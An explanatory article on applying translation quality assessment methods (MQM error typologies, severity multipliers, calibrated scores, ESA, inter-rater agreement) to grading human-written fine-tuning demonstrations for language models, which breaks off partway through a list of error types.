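# Using translation quality assessment to grade human-written demonstrations for language models

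## What is being graded, and why look to translation for a method?

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text will continue, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its developers first train it on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting base model can continue almost anything fluently, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow requests. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it further, partly on demonstrations, which are example answers to prompts, written by people for the model to imitate. Training on demonstrations is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

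Someone has to decide which demonstrations are good enough. Professional translators have long faced much the same decision about translated texts, and they use translation quality assessment to make it. A reviewer marks each error in a text and assigns it a type from a fixed list and a severity level. The marks add up to a score, and reviewers train together until they mark errors consistently. Applying this practice to demonstrations is plausible, but apparently no one has tried it in full.

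### What a demonstration is

The writers' guidelines for PLLuM, a family of Polish language models funded by Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs, include a prompt about whether coffee is better than tea. *The PLLuM Instruction Corpus* (Pęzik, Żarnecki and colleagues, 2025) describes the models' instruction data. The suggested answer is that it depends on individual preference: some people cannot imagine life without coffee, others dislike it, many drink tea, and both are popular in Poland. This answer meets the guidelines' requirement of neutrality on matters of taste, but many other answers would too.

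During SFT the model takes in the prompt and then, at each position in the answer, assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model so that the token the writer actually used becomes more probable. If x is the prompt and y1 to yn are the tokens of the answer, training drives down this quantity:

loss = −[log p(y1 | x) + log p(y2 | x, y1) + … + log p(yn | x, y1, …, yn−1)]

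*Post-training an LLM with human data* (Bhatia, 2026) describes a deliberately silly example in which Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, used 100 demonstrations to teach a small base model to answer like a pirate. The average loss per token fell from 2.82 to 0.60. If the loss uses natural logarithms, the typical probability the model assigned to the writer's next token rose from about 6% to about 55%.

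The formula has no term for quality. It treats a wrong date and a correct explanation alike, as tokens to reproduce, so any sorting of good from bad has to happen before training. Even a small number of examples can affect a model. Pęzik and colleagues found that fewer than 100 well-written e-mails were enough to fix their models' e-mail conventions.

### Who still writes them

There is no good industry-wide figure for the share of demonstrations that people write in 2026, mainly because developers don't release the data. Pęzik and colleagues reviewed the documentation of twelve model families and found that only two came with their full instruction data. Still, the trend is clearly toward model-written answers. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on this stage of training, Lambert judges that they have "largely won" for SFT, because strong models now write better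 answers than most people can at scale. He makes an exception for some of the hardest reasoning problems. He adds that, apart from comparing models' answers, the people who supply training data now mainly write prompts or work on tasks at the edge of what models can do.

In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) put the price of one human preference judgement at about $1.30 and that of a synthetic equivalent at between one and two cents. At every budget where they trained on both, the synthetic data did at least as well as the human data on helpfulness. Choosing between two answers is less work than writing one, so the comparison applies only loosely to demonstrations.

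PLLuM, by contrast, made substantial use of human writers. Its training set held 38,106 "organic" items (49% of the total), alongside 44% that the team converted automatically from existing datasets and 7% that models wrote. The share that people wrote from scratch is below 49%, since the organic items include some that writers adapted from open datasets and some dialogues in which they corrected a model's replies. The team paid for human work partly because models trained mostly on English tend to carry English habits into Polish. A more general reason to use human writers is variety. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) compared human and model-written training answers and found that the models' answers were about three times as long on average and less diverse.

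People also still write demonstrations of professional work. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", describes a project at Mercor, a company that sells training data. Several hundred people were inventing questions that users might ask, writing an ideal answer to each, and listing in detail what makes an answer ideal. Each task took hours. If the pay matched the $45 an hour in the advertisement that led one of them there, each item cost roughly $100 or more in wages. A careful method of grading is much easier to justify for these items than for the pirate demonstrations, which cost 50 pence each.

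### How reviewers check them now

The PLLuM project describes its review in unusual detail. More than 50 people wrote for the project on employment contracts. All were graduates, most of them in linguistics or another humanities subject. New writers spent four weeks learning the guidelines, which the team kept revising, and the writers met weekly to discuss current tasks. A senior colleague with a doctorate reviewed every item and sent back comments on any problems.

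The guidelines amount to a specification, the written requirements a reviewer judges a text against. Some requirements are concrete enough to check off. For example, a quiz needs at least five questions and an answer key, a review must collect facts about its subject without giving a verdict, and an answer about rules must point to the regulation behind any flat prohibition it states.

The project did not count errors, and its list of quality measures contains no error typology, severity levels or pass mark. The team also declined to compute inter-rater agreement, the extent to which different people give the same marks to the same text. Pęzik and colleagues argue that agreement scores suit labelling and rating tasks with definite answers, but not the writing of e-mails or long dialogues.

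They are right about the writing, since two good writers with the same prompt will produce different e-mails without either having failed. But two reviewers who read the same e-mail can agree or disagree about whether it contains a false statement or skips half of the request, and one can measure their agreement however free the writing was. PLLuM used only one senior reader per item, so there was no way to know whether another would have sent back the same items.

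More than one project sets agreement aside. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) audited 2,667 annotation tasks from research papers of 2018 to 2025, using a language model to extract the details. They scored each task on how much of the relevant information the paper reported, and treated agreement as irrelevant wherever one person does the work alone, including in text-writing tasks. Only 18.7% of the tasks had any report of how the annotators were trained, and 34.1% had published guidelines. Annotators may have been trained for the other tasks too, but readers can learn little from training that wasn't reported.

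Other documented processes are lighter than PLLuM's. In Prolific's pirate run, ten participants rewrote 100 drafts from the base model in just over an hour, with one writer per prompt. Bhatia describes no second reader at this stage. The reasoning is that each prompt needs only one demonstration, and that money for repeated judgements is better spent later, when people compare pairs of answers. Five people judged every pair at that later stage. This reasoning is sensible, but a second person could review a demonstration without writing another one. At Mercor, other workers later reviewed each finished item, though the feature does not specify how.

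*SFT*, an undated documentation page from Scale AI, another large vendor, describes a task as consisting of a prompt, a model's response and a human-written response that the company calls optimal. The ratings it describes, for qualities such as truthfulness and tone, apply to the model's response, with the human-written response serving as the standard.

*InstructLR* (2025), which builds instruction data for languages with few resources, comes closest to error-type review. Native speakers of languages such as Bambara and Fulfulde checked the items after a compulsory 40-minute training session, and their guidelines focused on distinguishing types of error. The training was much shorter than PLLuM's four weeks, and none of the reviewers had formal experience of linguistic annotation.

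### Why translation, and where the likeness stops

Translations and demonstrations pose similar grading problems. Both are free text with many acceptable versions, so comparing them with a single reference answer is not enough. Paid writers produce both to somebody else's specification, usually in quantity. Translation agencies commonly check a sample of a large job instead of every page, and a buyer of tens of thousands of demonstrations will often have to do the same, although PLLuM managed a complete review. The commercial arrangements are harder to compare. Lambert describes contracts for preference data in which buyer and vendor agree on long written instructions. The data then arrives in weekly batches, and more of the early batches are thrown away. He cautions that buying written answers is different, with less time pressure.

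The main difference is that a translation has a source text. If the original gives Tuesday and the translation gives Wednesday, a reviewer can mark an error without knowing anything about the meeting. A reviewer can also find a missing sentence by comparing the two texts. The answer about coffee and tea has no source text, so a reviewer has to know or look up whether both drinks are popular in Poland, and cannot consult any document to decide whether the answer should also have mentioned caffeine.

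Whether a reviewer has a source text to check a demonstration against depends on the prompt. Summaries, extractions, paraphrases and translations all have one. Prolific's rewriters worked from a draft and had to keep to its content, although the draft itself could be wrong. But knowledge questions made up 43% of PLLuM's human-written items, and for most of those the reviewer can only check the answer against facts about the world.

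The evidence for borrowing from translation is stronger for some parts of the method than for others. In translation, people have long marked and weighted errors and measured how well reviewers agree, most prominently with MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics). Researchers have also tried marking errors in long written answers, as in HaluQuestQA, a set of answers in which experts marked the faulty passages. Projects that collect demonstrations have documented their use of specifications, reviewer training and senior review, and one of them, *InstructLR*, also sorted errors by type to some extent. The full combination would apply a fixed list of error types, severity weights, a pass mark, and reviewers who have shown that they mark alike to demonstrations. It is a proposal that no published project appears to have tried.

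### Scores, and how to read agreement

Counting errors is a form of analytic scoring, which builds a score from separately marked errors or criteria. Holistic scoring gives the whole text a single judgement. For example, an answer about a medicine might read well but contain two typing errors and give ten times the correct dose. A holistic reviewer might give it one point out of five. An analytic reviewer would record two minor errors and a critical one and mark where they are, which tells the writer more and gives a second reviewer specific judgements to dispute.

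Either kind of score can be unreliable or invalid. A score is reliable if another reviewer, or the same one next week, would arrive at the same result, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. If the reviewers of the medicine answer count only typing errors, they will all find two. Their score is perfectly reliable but invalid, because they have rated a dangerous answer as nearly clean. High agreement therefore cannot establish that a score is worth having, although low agreement is fairly good evidence that it is not.

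The usual measure of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement that reviewers actually show with the disagreement that chance would produce:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two reviewers each pass or fail the same ten demonstrations and differ on two, their raw agreement is 80%. In one batch, they both pass four and both fail four. Their 20 verdicts include ten passes and ten fails, so two verdicts drawn at random will differ 53% of the time. Alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.53, or 0.62. In another batch, they both pass eight, and each fails one that the other passes. Their verdicts now include 18 passes and two fails, so random pairs differ only 19% of the time, and alpha is about −0.06. The raw agreement is the same in both batches, but in the second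 the reviewers never fail the same demonstration.

One would expect competent writers to produce batches of the second sort, so this problem matters in practice. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that their human annotators agreed 79.2% of the time overall, with an average alpha of 0.585, but alpha was negative for one attribute that papers rarely report. They attribute this to the scarcity of cases rather than to real disagreement. Banerjee and colleagues report a similar effect with Cohen's kappa, a measure closely related to alpha for two raters. Two people comparing answers for helpfulness agreed 80% of the time, with a kappa of 0.58, while two model judges agreed 84% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.44.

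Krippendorff usually recommends relying on data with an alpha of 0.80 or above and drawing only tentative conclusions from data with an alpha between about 0.67 and 0.80. Many published studies of language data accept lower values. Alpha can also give more weight to larger disagreements, so it falls less when two reviewers rate the same error minor and major than when they rate it minor and critical.

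Alpha is awkward when reviewers mark stretches of text, since there is no fixed list of items on which to agree. Researchers then often use the F1 score, which combines two proportions. Suppose a trainee marks ten errors in a demonstration, an experienced reviewer marks eight, and six of the marks coincide. The trainee's precision is 6/10, the share of the trainee's marks that the experienced reviewer shares. The recall is 6/8, the share of the experienced reviewer's marks that the trainee found. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

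F1 = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 ÷ (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67

F1 stays the same if the two reviewers swap roles, which is useful when neither one's marks can be treated as the correct answer. However, it doesn't correct for chance agreement, and it depends heavily on what counts as a match. If the rule requires an exact match, and only three of those six marks begin and end at the same words, F1 drops to 0.33.

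## How does translation assessment turn errors into a score?

Translation companies took up error counting because reviewers who gave only their opinion kept contradicting one another. In the mid-1990s, an American company sent the Korean version of a computer-equipment manual to an outside reviewer, who called it unusable and wanted it completely redone. A second reviewer called it excellent. Korean has seven levels of formality, and the translator had chosen a moderately formal one, while the first reviewer wanted something more formal. A written instruction about formality, given before the translation began, would have prevented the dispute.

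### From scorecards to a shared standard

The industry's first remedy was the scorecard, a spreadsheet in which reviewers tallied errors under two to fifteen headings to get a percentage. Each company chose its own headings, so a translation could do well on one scorecard and badly on another. The tallies also didn't show where each error was in the text, which made them hard to check.

Two shared schemes appeared in the 1990s. SAE J2450, written for car-service manuals, had a handful of error types, two severity levels and a numeric weight for each combination. It left out style. The LISA QA Model, from a trade association for companies that adapt software to foreign markets, had three severity levels and more error types. TAUS's *The 8 most used standards and metrics for Translation Quality Evaluation* counts 20, 25 or 123 of them, depending on how one counts. The LISA model became the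 industry's de facto standard and was still its most common shared scheme in 2015, although most users altered it.

MQM came out of an EU-funded research project, and its developers published it in 2014. They had compared nine existing schemes and software tools and found 145 kinds of error among them. Only one kind, failure to use the required terminology, appeared in all nine. They therefore compiled a master list of defined error types from which each user would pick the relevant ones. TAUS, an industry group, had meanwhile published its own shorter typology, and the two teams merged their lists in 2014 and 2015. The MQM Council, a volunteer body of specialists, has since revised the merged list into MQM 2.0. *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* (Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues, 2024) sets out the current version and its scoring formulas.

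There is also an international standard, ISO 5060 (*Translation services*), published in February 2024. It gives guidance on evaluating translations with error types and penalty points, which add up to an error score and lead to a quality rating. It covers human translation, raw machine translation and machine translation corrected by a person, and a human does the evaluation in every case. *New ISO Standard 5060 Focuses on Human Evaluation to Ensure Translation Quality*, an article in the language-industry publication Slator, lists the standard's seven error categories, which match the top level of MQM, and its three severity levels. According to the standard's scope, the guidance can also support the evaluation of source texts before anyone translates them. This matters for demonstrations because the drafters evidently thought that parts of the method would work on original writing.

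### Specification, error types and sample

Most of the decisions that determine a score are made before the reviewer reads anything. *A Tutorial on Translation Quality Evaluation* (2025) assigns these decisions to a project manager and the marking of errors to a professional translator. It advises readers who are not translators to find one to mark the errors.

The project manager begins with the specification. MQM bases its contents on ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Language Translation*, whose current edition dates from 2025. The 2014 edition listed 21 points to settle, covering the finished text, the project and the working process. W3C's working glossary, *MQM Terminology*, defines an error as a breach of a rule of good writing or good translation "according to specifications". Something that a reviewer dislikes but the specification permits is therefore not an error, though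 it may show that the client needs a better specification. If the client never wrote one, *Preliminary Stage*, the tutorial's chapter on preparation, recommends reconstructing it from what is known about the job. For a demonstration, the nearest equivalent of a specification is the prompt and the project's guidelines for writers.

Next, the manager selects error types that match the specification. MQM arranges these types in a tree. For example, mistranslation is a type of accuracy error, and one type of mistranslation is the false friend, a foreign word that resembles a familiar one but means something else. Few users need the whole tree. MQM Core is a ready-made selection of the seven top-level dimensions and the most common types beneath them. A short list is usually better, because reviewers can often agree on a broad category when they can't agree on a narrow one.

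| Dimension | What it covers | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Terminology | The vocabulary of a subject or an organisation | A manual uses two names for the same valve |
| Accuracy | Agreement with the meaning of the source text, with nothing added, left out or changed | "Tuesday" becomes "Wednesday" |
| Linguistic conventions | Grammar, spelling, punctuation and other rules of well-formed language | A plural subject has a singular verb |
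| Style | Suitable usage, and compliance with the client's style guide | Slang turns up in an annual report |
| Locale conventions | Local formats for dates, numbers, addresses and the like | A German text has dates in American order |
| Audience appropriateness | Whether the content suits its readers and the place where they live | A manual for Germany describes earth wires as bare copper, as in the United States, though German ones have green and yellow insulation |
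| Design and markup | Layout, formatting and links | A button is too small for its translated label |

The dimensions and their names have changed over the years. The W3C glossary still uses "fluency" for linguistic conventions and "verity" for what is now called audience appropriateness. An earlier W3C typology also had an eighth dimension, for faults in how the original was prepared for foreign markets.

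Lommel and colleagues define accuracy as correspondence between source and translation, as distinct from factual correctness, so a translator who faithfully reproduces a false statement has made no accuracy error. MQM can cover some mismatches between a text and the world, as in the wire example, but under a category other than accuracy.

Each error type also gets a weight, normally 1. A client might raise the weight of accuracy errors for legal documents, or of style errors for advertisements.

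Finally, the manager chooses a sample. Lommel and colleagues recommend reading everything where possible, but concede that no one has the resources to do so. Traditional samples run from 500 to 5,000 words, and scores from much shorter ones are unreliable. The word count usually comes from the source text, although ISO 5060 also permits counting the words of the translation. Anyone scoring a demonstration without a source text would have to count the words of the answer.

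### Marking an error

The reviewer reads the sample against the source, highlights each error span, and gives it a type and a severity level. Reviewers need rules for counting errors, because the same fault can be marked once or split into three. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), a large study of machine translation at Google, includes the instructions given to its professional translators. Under these instructions, two mistranslated words in a sentence count as two errors. If the same few words contain several errors, the reviewer records only the most severe or, if they are equally severe, the one whose type comes first in the typology. A phrase that looks doubtful alone but works in the context of the whole document is not an error.

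Scoring also needs rules for missing text and repeated errors. Missing text leaves nothing to highlight in the translation, so Freitag and colleagues let reviewers mark the passage in the source instead. A translator who gets one term wrong may repeat the error forty times. The W3C glossary describes an option for reducing the count when the same wording repeatedly produces the same type of error. Without such a rule, one badly chosen term could cause an otherwise sound translation to fail.

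MQM's default is to use four severity levels, each with a multiplier:

| Severity level | Definition | Multiplier | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | A matter of preference, or an error that is not the translator's fault | 0 | The client changes an approved term after delivery |
| Minor | Has a limited effect on how usable, understandable or reliable the text is | 1 | "To who it may concern" |
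| Major | Seriously affects use or understanding, because the meaning changes or because the error is in a prominent place | 5 | A book about insects renders the Italian *ape* (bee) as "monkey" |
| Critical | Makes the whole text unfit for its purpose, or risks serious physical, financial or reputational harm | 25 | The weight limit of a centrifuge changes from 2 pounds to 2 kilograms |

These definitions are based on an error's effect on the reader, which depends on the text's purpose. *Preliminary Stage* points out that the same error can be critical in one project and minor in another. Severity and type weight are therefore separate judgements. The reviewer decides the severity of each error in context, while the project manager sets the weight of each error type in advance.

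The multipliers are defaults too. Smartling, a translation software company, lets its customers change them but not the four levels, according to its *What is MQM*.

### From penalty points to a pass or fail

Once the reviewer has finished, the rest is arithmetic. The first step adds up the penalty points:

absolute penalty total = sum of (number of errors × severity multiplier × error type weight)

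The sum covers every combination of error type and severity level. *Automatic Calculation & Follow-Up Stage* (2025), the tutorial's chapter on scoring, gives an example with three error types. Three minor errors of the first type, which has a weight of 1, add 3 points. Two major errors of the second type, which has a weight of 2, add 2 × 5 × 2 = 20 points, where 5 is the severity multiplier for a major error. Seven minor errors of the third type add 7 points, for a total of 30.

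Thirty points would be a lot for one page and very few for a book, so the second step adjusts for length:

normed penalty total = absolute penalty total × 1,000 ÷ number of words in the sample

If the sample in the tutorial's example had 1,500 words, the normed penalty total would be 20 points per 1,000 words. One can then express the result as a raw score out of 100:

raw score = 100 − (absolute penalty total ÷ number of words × 100)

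In this case the raw score is 98. It is safer to read the raw score as an index of penalty points than as a percentage of correct words, because a single wrong digit that makes a critical error carries the same penalty as 25 words with a minor error each, and a bad enough translation can score below zero. Lommel and colleagues loosely describe the raw score as the share of the text that is free of errors.

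Raw scores are awkward to use because nearly all acceptable translations fall between about 97 and 100. Score calibration stretches that narrow band. The people commissioning the work decide how many penalty points per 1,000 words they will accept, and choose any convenient number as the pass mark. Two more formulas do the rest:

scaling factor = (100 − pass mark) ÷ acceptable penalty points per 1,000 words

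calibrated score = 100 − (normed penalty total × scaling factor)

In Lommel and colleagues' example, the client accepts 20 penalty points per 1,000 words and wants a pass mark of 85. The scaling factor is (100 − 85) ÷ 20, or 0.75. A translation with 15.6 penalty points per 1,000 words has a raw score of 98.44, against a raw threshold of 98. Multiplying 15.6 by 0.75 gives 11.7, so the calibrated score is 100 − 11.7, or 88.3, and the translation passes.

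Calibration is most useful to an organisation that handles several kinds of text. Lommel and colleagues suggest that a buyer of legal translation might accept only 5 points per 1,000 words, while a buyer of technical help that users write for one another might accept 28. Their raw thresholds would be 99.5 and 97.2, which are easy to mix up. With a pass mark of 85 for everything, the same 15.6 points would lead to these results:

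| Use | Points accepted per 1,000 words | Raw threshold | Scaling factor | Calibrated score at 15.6 points | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal text | 5 | 99.5 | 3.00 | 53.2 | Fail |
| Published example | 20 | 98.0 | 0.75 | 88.3 | Pass |
| User-to-user help | 28 | 97.2 | 0.54 | 91.6 | Pass |

The table also shows how little the pass mark itself matters. Changing it from 85 to 90 would alter every calibrated score and no result, since a text passes whenever its normed penalty total is within the accepted number of points. All the strictness lies in that number. (Lommel and colleagues pass a text that lands exactly on the mark, whereas *Preliminary Stage* requires it to score above the mark, so a project should state which rule it follows.)

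To set the number, Lommel and colleagues suggest asking stakeholders how many minor errors they would tolerate in 1,000 words, and how many major ones. If they answer ten minor errors or two major ones, the number is 10 points. Lommel and colleagues also quote an organisation that started from its own records. Its reviewers had marked errors for years but accepted or rejected texts on overall impression, rejecting some with two or three errors and accepting others with twenty. The organisation calculated the average number of errors at which reviewers began to reject texts, then tried several sets of weights to find which came closest to that threshold. It tested its choice on live translations, asking reviewers each time whether the score matched their own impression. A demonstration project that already keeps its reviewers' verdicts could do the same.

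Averaging over a sample can hide a dangerous error. Suppose a 5,000-word sample contains only one error, a critical one. Its 25 points come to 5 per 1,000 words, so under the rules of the published example the sample scores 96.25, well above the pass mark, even though the error might injure someone. For this reason, many organisations fail any text that contains a critical error, whatever its score. Averaging over a large batch of demonstrations could hide a lethal drug dose in the same way.

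The formulas are also linear, so a text ten times as long is allowed ten times the penalty points. But readers become less tolerant as errors accumulate over a long text, and the MQM Council has published a non-linear model to account for this.

### The version that machine translation researchers use

Freitag and colleagues wanted to rank translation systems, not to accept or reject a delivery, so they simplified MQM. They scored translations by segment, usually one or a few sentences. They dropped the critical level because its meaning depends on how a text will be used, and they expected reviewers of general material to disagree about which errors were critical and which were major. A minor error has a weight of 1 and a neutral error has a weight of 0. For major errors, they tried weights from 1 to 10 and chose 5, which gave the best balance between a stable ranking and the ability to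 tell systems apart.

There are two exceptions. The first is a minor punctuation error, which adds only 0.1 because it affects the look of a text more than its meaning and software can easily correct it. If the punctuation changes the meaning, as when the comma is missing from "Let's eat, grandma", the error is major and adds the full 5. The second exception is a segment too garbled to pick out separate errors, which gets a single "non-translation" mark worth 25 points. Reviewers mark at most five errors in any other segment, so 25 is the worst possible score and 0 the best. Three reviewers marked each segment, and the researchers averaged their totals.

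A segment with one major mistranslation, two minor grammar errors and a misplaced quotation mark gets 7.1 penalty points on the research scale and 8 with MQM's default multipliers. More importantly, the researchers do not divide the total by the number of words. This matters little when every system translates the same segments, because long ones count equally against all of them. Demonstrations answer different prompts and vary greatly in length, so a project that borrowed the research weights would still need to calculate points per 1,000 words.

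In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) stopped calculating scores from errors, partly because such scores depend on the length of the text. With the research formula, they point out, a text with two major errors loses 10 points, and the same text pasted in twice loses 20, though its quality has not changed. Reviewers can also mark one mistake as several errors. In their example, a German translation of "I've entered the burrata dimension" uses a verb for entering data, and the wrong main verb brings the wrong auxiliary verb with it. The reviewer marked both words, so a formula would deduct points twice for one bad choice.

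Error Span Annotation (ESA) works in two steps. Reviewers first highlight every error and label it minor or major, without assigning a type. If something is missing, they can select a marker at the end of the segment. They then give the segment an overall score from 0 to 100, with all their highlights still visible. The guidelines define 0 as no meaning preserved, 33 as some meaning preserved, 66 as most meaning preserved with few grammar mistakes, and 100 as perfect meaning and grammar. ESA therefore combines analytic and holistic scoring, because marking errors prepares reviewers to judge the segment as a whole but does not determine the score.

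The training exercises show what the second step adds. In one, trainees see several English translations of a German sentence meaning "The dog ran outside". If the translation has "walked", they mark a minor error and set the score to 80. If the dog "stayed inside", they mark a major error and set it to 20. If the dog is missing from the sentence, they also mark one major error, but set the score to 5. The research formula would take off 5 points for either major error. In another exercise, trainees highlight nothing but still set the score at around 70. An error count alone can't record a weakness that isn't tied to particular words, and open-ended answers can have such weaknesses.

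Kocmi and colleagues tested ESA on English-to-German translations from 12 machine systems and one human. Reviewers' median times averaged 34 seconds per segment with ESA and 49 with MQM. MQM also required trained specialists at twice the hourly pay, whereas ESA needed only translators or bilingual speakers. The two methods agreed equally well with an earlier, independent MQM ranking of the same translations. However, ESA doesn't record error types. Kocmi and colleagues accept this because they want to evaluate systems, not diagnose them, and they note that the marked errors can be classified later. Error types would matter more to a demonstration project that sends its reviewers' marks back to the writers, who need to know what kind of mistake they keep making.

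ESA has since become the usual method at WMT, an annual conference where developers enter their translation systems in a competition. The organisers used it in 2025 (*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, 2025) and again in 2026. *In the Blind* (2026) analyses the 2026 data, in which reviewers marked 561,481 error spans across 48 systems. They labelled 49.1% of the spans major and the rest minor, and the error-type field is empty for every span. The largest recent collections of marked translation errors therefore show where the errors are and how serious reviewers thought they were, but not what kinds of errors they were.

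Researchers have not settled on one design. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) calls both MQM and ESA de facto gold standards at WMT and describes a newer protocol called RATE, which *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) presents in full. RATE has five severity labels but only two error types, errors that affect meaning and errors that do not. Reviewers score accuracy and fluency separately, but the overall score again comes from the severities of the marked errors.

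*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) kept the direct score but showed reviewers several translations of the same document side by side, with scores in steps of 5. Reviewers needed 53.7 seconds per segment with three translations on the screen, compared with 77.8 seconds with one. Most demonstration projects could not copy the side-by-side display, because they pay for only one answer to each prompt. They could more easily adapt the score descriptions, which refer partly to the work still needed: little or no proofreading at 85 and above, substantial revision between 45 and 60, and a complete retranslation at 20 or below.

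## Which error types carry over to a written answer?

Most of MQM's error types could apply to a demonstration, because they don't depend on a source text. W3C's glossary describes MQM's list as a typology of writing errors as well as translation errors. A 2018 draft from W3C's *Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) Community Group* labels each of its hundred-odd types by whether it can occur in a source text, a translation or both. Grammar mistakes, ambiguity and broken links can occur in both, but accuracy errors can occur only in a translation, so accuracy is the one dimension a demonstration project would have to rebuild.

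### The six dimensions that need little change

The whole linguistic conventions dimension carries over. A spelling mistake is a mistake in a translation or a written answer, and under W3C's draft, reviewers may not use this dimension for anything they can detect only by comparing two texts. In 2018 the dimension also covered incoherence and self-contradiction, such as a manual that tells readers to send bug reports to a mailing list on one page and to an online tracker on another. The draft recommends judging coherence holistically, since a text can make no sense even when every sentence is fine, but it also says that reviewers who call a text incoherent should point to particular passages.

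Terminology errors carry over with a small adjustment. Translators often work from a client's list of approved terms, but a demonstration project may have no such list. MQM has a separate error type for terms that break the conventions of the field, which the reviewer has to know well enough to notice the error. For example, a financial text should have "debit" where an outsider might write "deduct".

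Style errors depend on written guidelines. For example, reviewers can mark a pompous answer as an error only if the people running the project have already told the writers that the model should sound plain and friendly.

Audience appropriateness may matter more for demonstrations than for translations. W3C's examples include a text that assumes knowledge of particle physics that its readers lack, and repair instructions that wreck the device and could injure the person following them. Both faults usually come from the author rather than the translator. Some prompts identify the audience for a demonstration ("explain this to my ten-year-old"), but many don't, and for those the guidelines have to describe a typical reader.

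The same problem affects locale conventions. A reviewer can't tell whether 06/07 is the right way to write a date without knowing where the reader lives. Content that is wrong for the reader's country is a more serious error than a wrong format, and MQM puts it under audience appropriateness. For example, a flawless account of English law is the wrong answer for a tenant in Scotland who asks about deposits, even if every date and currency sign is correct.

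Design and markup shrinks to what a chat window can display, mainly headings, lists, tables, code and links. Margins and letter spacing drop out.

### Accuracy becomes three separate checks

A translation reviewer can find wrong, missing and added content by consulting one document, the source text. For a demonstration, each of these checks needs different evidence. The reviewer checks truth by comparing the answer with facts about the world, and faithfulness by comparing it with the prompt and any supplied material. To check completeness, the reviewer has to work out what the prompt required and look for what is missing.

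Suppose a prompt includes a landlord's letter and asks for a summary and an opinion on whether the rent increase is legal. An answer is unfaithful to the letter if it misquotes the new rent, false if it gives the wrong statutory notice period, and incomplete if it doesn't address the legal question. If the letter misstates the law, a summary could be both faithful and false. A translator who repeated the landlord's mistake would have made no accuracy error, but the writer of this demonstration would have, because the prompt asked whether the increase was legal.

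Additions also need different treatment. A translator normally may not add anything, but the writer of a demonstration is expected to supply new content, which makes up almost all of the answer. New content is an error only if it is false, irrelevant, or, when the answer should use only the supplied material, unsupported by that material.

The 2018 draft of MQM already includes a form of completeness, an error type for original texts that leave out necessary content. Its example is a set of instructions for restarting a diesel generator that skips a crucial step. This error type is separate from omission, which covers content in the source that is missing from the translation. Trying a procedure can show that a step is missing, but it is much harder to settle what an explanation of inflation should have included.

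### DONKII: errors in existing training data

Two projects have built error types for material close to demonstrations. Weber-Genzel, Litschko and colleagues (2023), in *DONKII*, examined three collections of instruction-tuning data, the pairs of instructions and answers that developers use for SFT. They found six categories of error:

| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect output | An answer that is missing, mislabelled, ungrammatical or not what the instruction asked for | For the greatest common factor of 2, 4 and 2008, the answer gives that of 2, 4 and 8 |
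| Factual knowledge and mathematics | False or time-dependent statements, and wrong sums | The average of 10, 12 and 15 comes out as 12.67 |
| Noise | Technical debris | The word "NoInput" fills an empty field |
| Underspecified input | A request with too little information to carry out | Sort ten fruits into three categories, with no categories given |
| Model-modality mismatch | A request that needs images, tables or web access, which a text-only model lacks | Summarise the article at this web address |
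| Formatting | Corrupted spacing or punctuation | "togotothe tidepool" |

Weber-Genzel and colleagues labelled each collection differently. The Public Pool of Prompts consists of older datasets that volunteers converted into instructions and answers. The researchers ranked its tasks by the probability a model assigned to the answers, read examples from the 20 least probable tasks, and corrected the faults they found. The errors in this part of DONKII are artificial, because the researchers then planted similar faults in randomly chosen tasks, for instance by blanking out answers or cutting prompts in half.

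Super-Natural Instructions is another converted collection, but its creators put it through peer review. Weber-Genzel and colleagues compared the versions before and after the last round of review and found 455 tasks in which at least one answer had changed. Two of them and a master's student kept the 17 tasks where all three agreed that at least 90% of the changed items had contained an error.

An OpenAI model wrote the answers in the third collection, Alpaca, and volunteers later published a partly corrected version. The researchers took 300 items missing from the corrected version and paired each with the most similar item in it. Three of the researchers judged whether one item was clearly better because the other contained an error, without knowing which item came from the corrected version. Under the guidelines, they were to call the two items equal if they were unsure, felt that their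 preference was strongly subjective, or saw only a difference in formatting.

The annotators worked alone first and then held a round-table discussion, and an item counted as an error only if everyone agreed. Weber-Genzel and colleagues preferred this to a majority vote because even experts sometimes missed crucial details and changed their minds once a colleague pointed them out. A vote would have counted those oversights as opinions. They acknowledge that, with this method, they could not reliably estimate inter-rater agreement. A demonstration project could avoid this problem by saving each reviewer's marks before the discussion.

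Of the 146 faulty Alpaca items, 77 had noise, 29 needed images, tables or tools, and 13 were underspecified. Only 27 had an incorrect output or a factual error. A 2022 model wrote the data, so these proportions can't be used to predict what human writers get wrong. But they show that a reviewer who looks only at the answer may miss much of what is wrong with a training example.

DONKII falls well short of a full translation-style assessment because its annotators judged whole items instead of marking error spans, and it had no severity levels. Its categories also leave out toxicity and safety, which Weber-Genzel and colleagues thought needed specialised treatment. The modality category is dated, because many models can now read images and browse the web. A request to summarise a web page is faulty only if the project's specification excludes such tools.

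### HaluQuestQA: marking spans in long answers

HaluQuestQA (Sachdeva, Song and colleagues, 2024) is closer to the translation method and was inspired by error marking in machine translation research. The researchers collected 698 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, along with the highest-voted human answer to each. They had GPT-4 answer the same questions at similar length. The answers averaged about 100 words.

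The questions covered seven fields, and the team recruited three people with relevant degrees for each through Prolific, after a pilot with ten questions per field. The experts saw the two answers in random order, highlighted faulty passages, gave a written reason for each mark and chose the better answer. This took 15 to 20 minutes per question. Altogether they marked about 1,800 spans of five types:

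- Question misconception: the question rests on a false assumption.
- Factuality: a statement in the answer is wrong.
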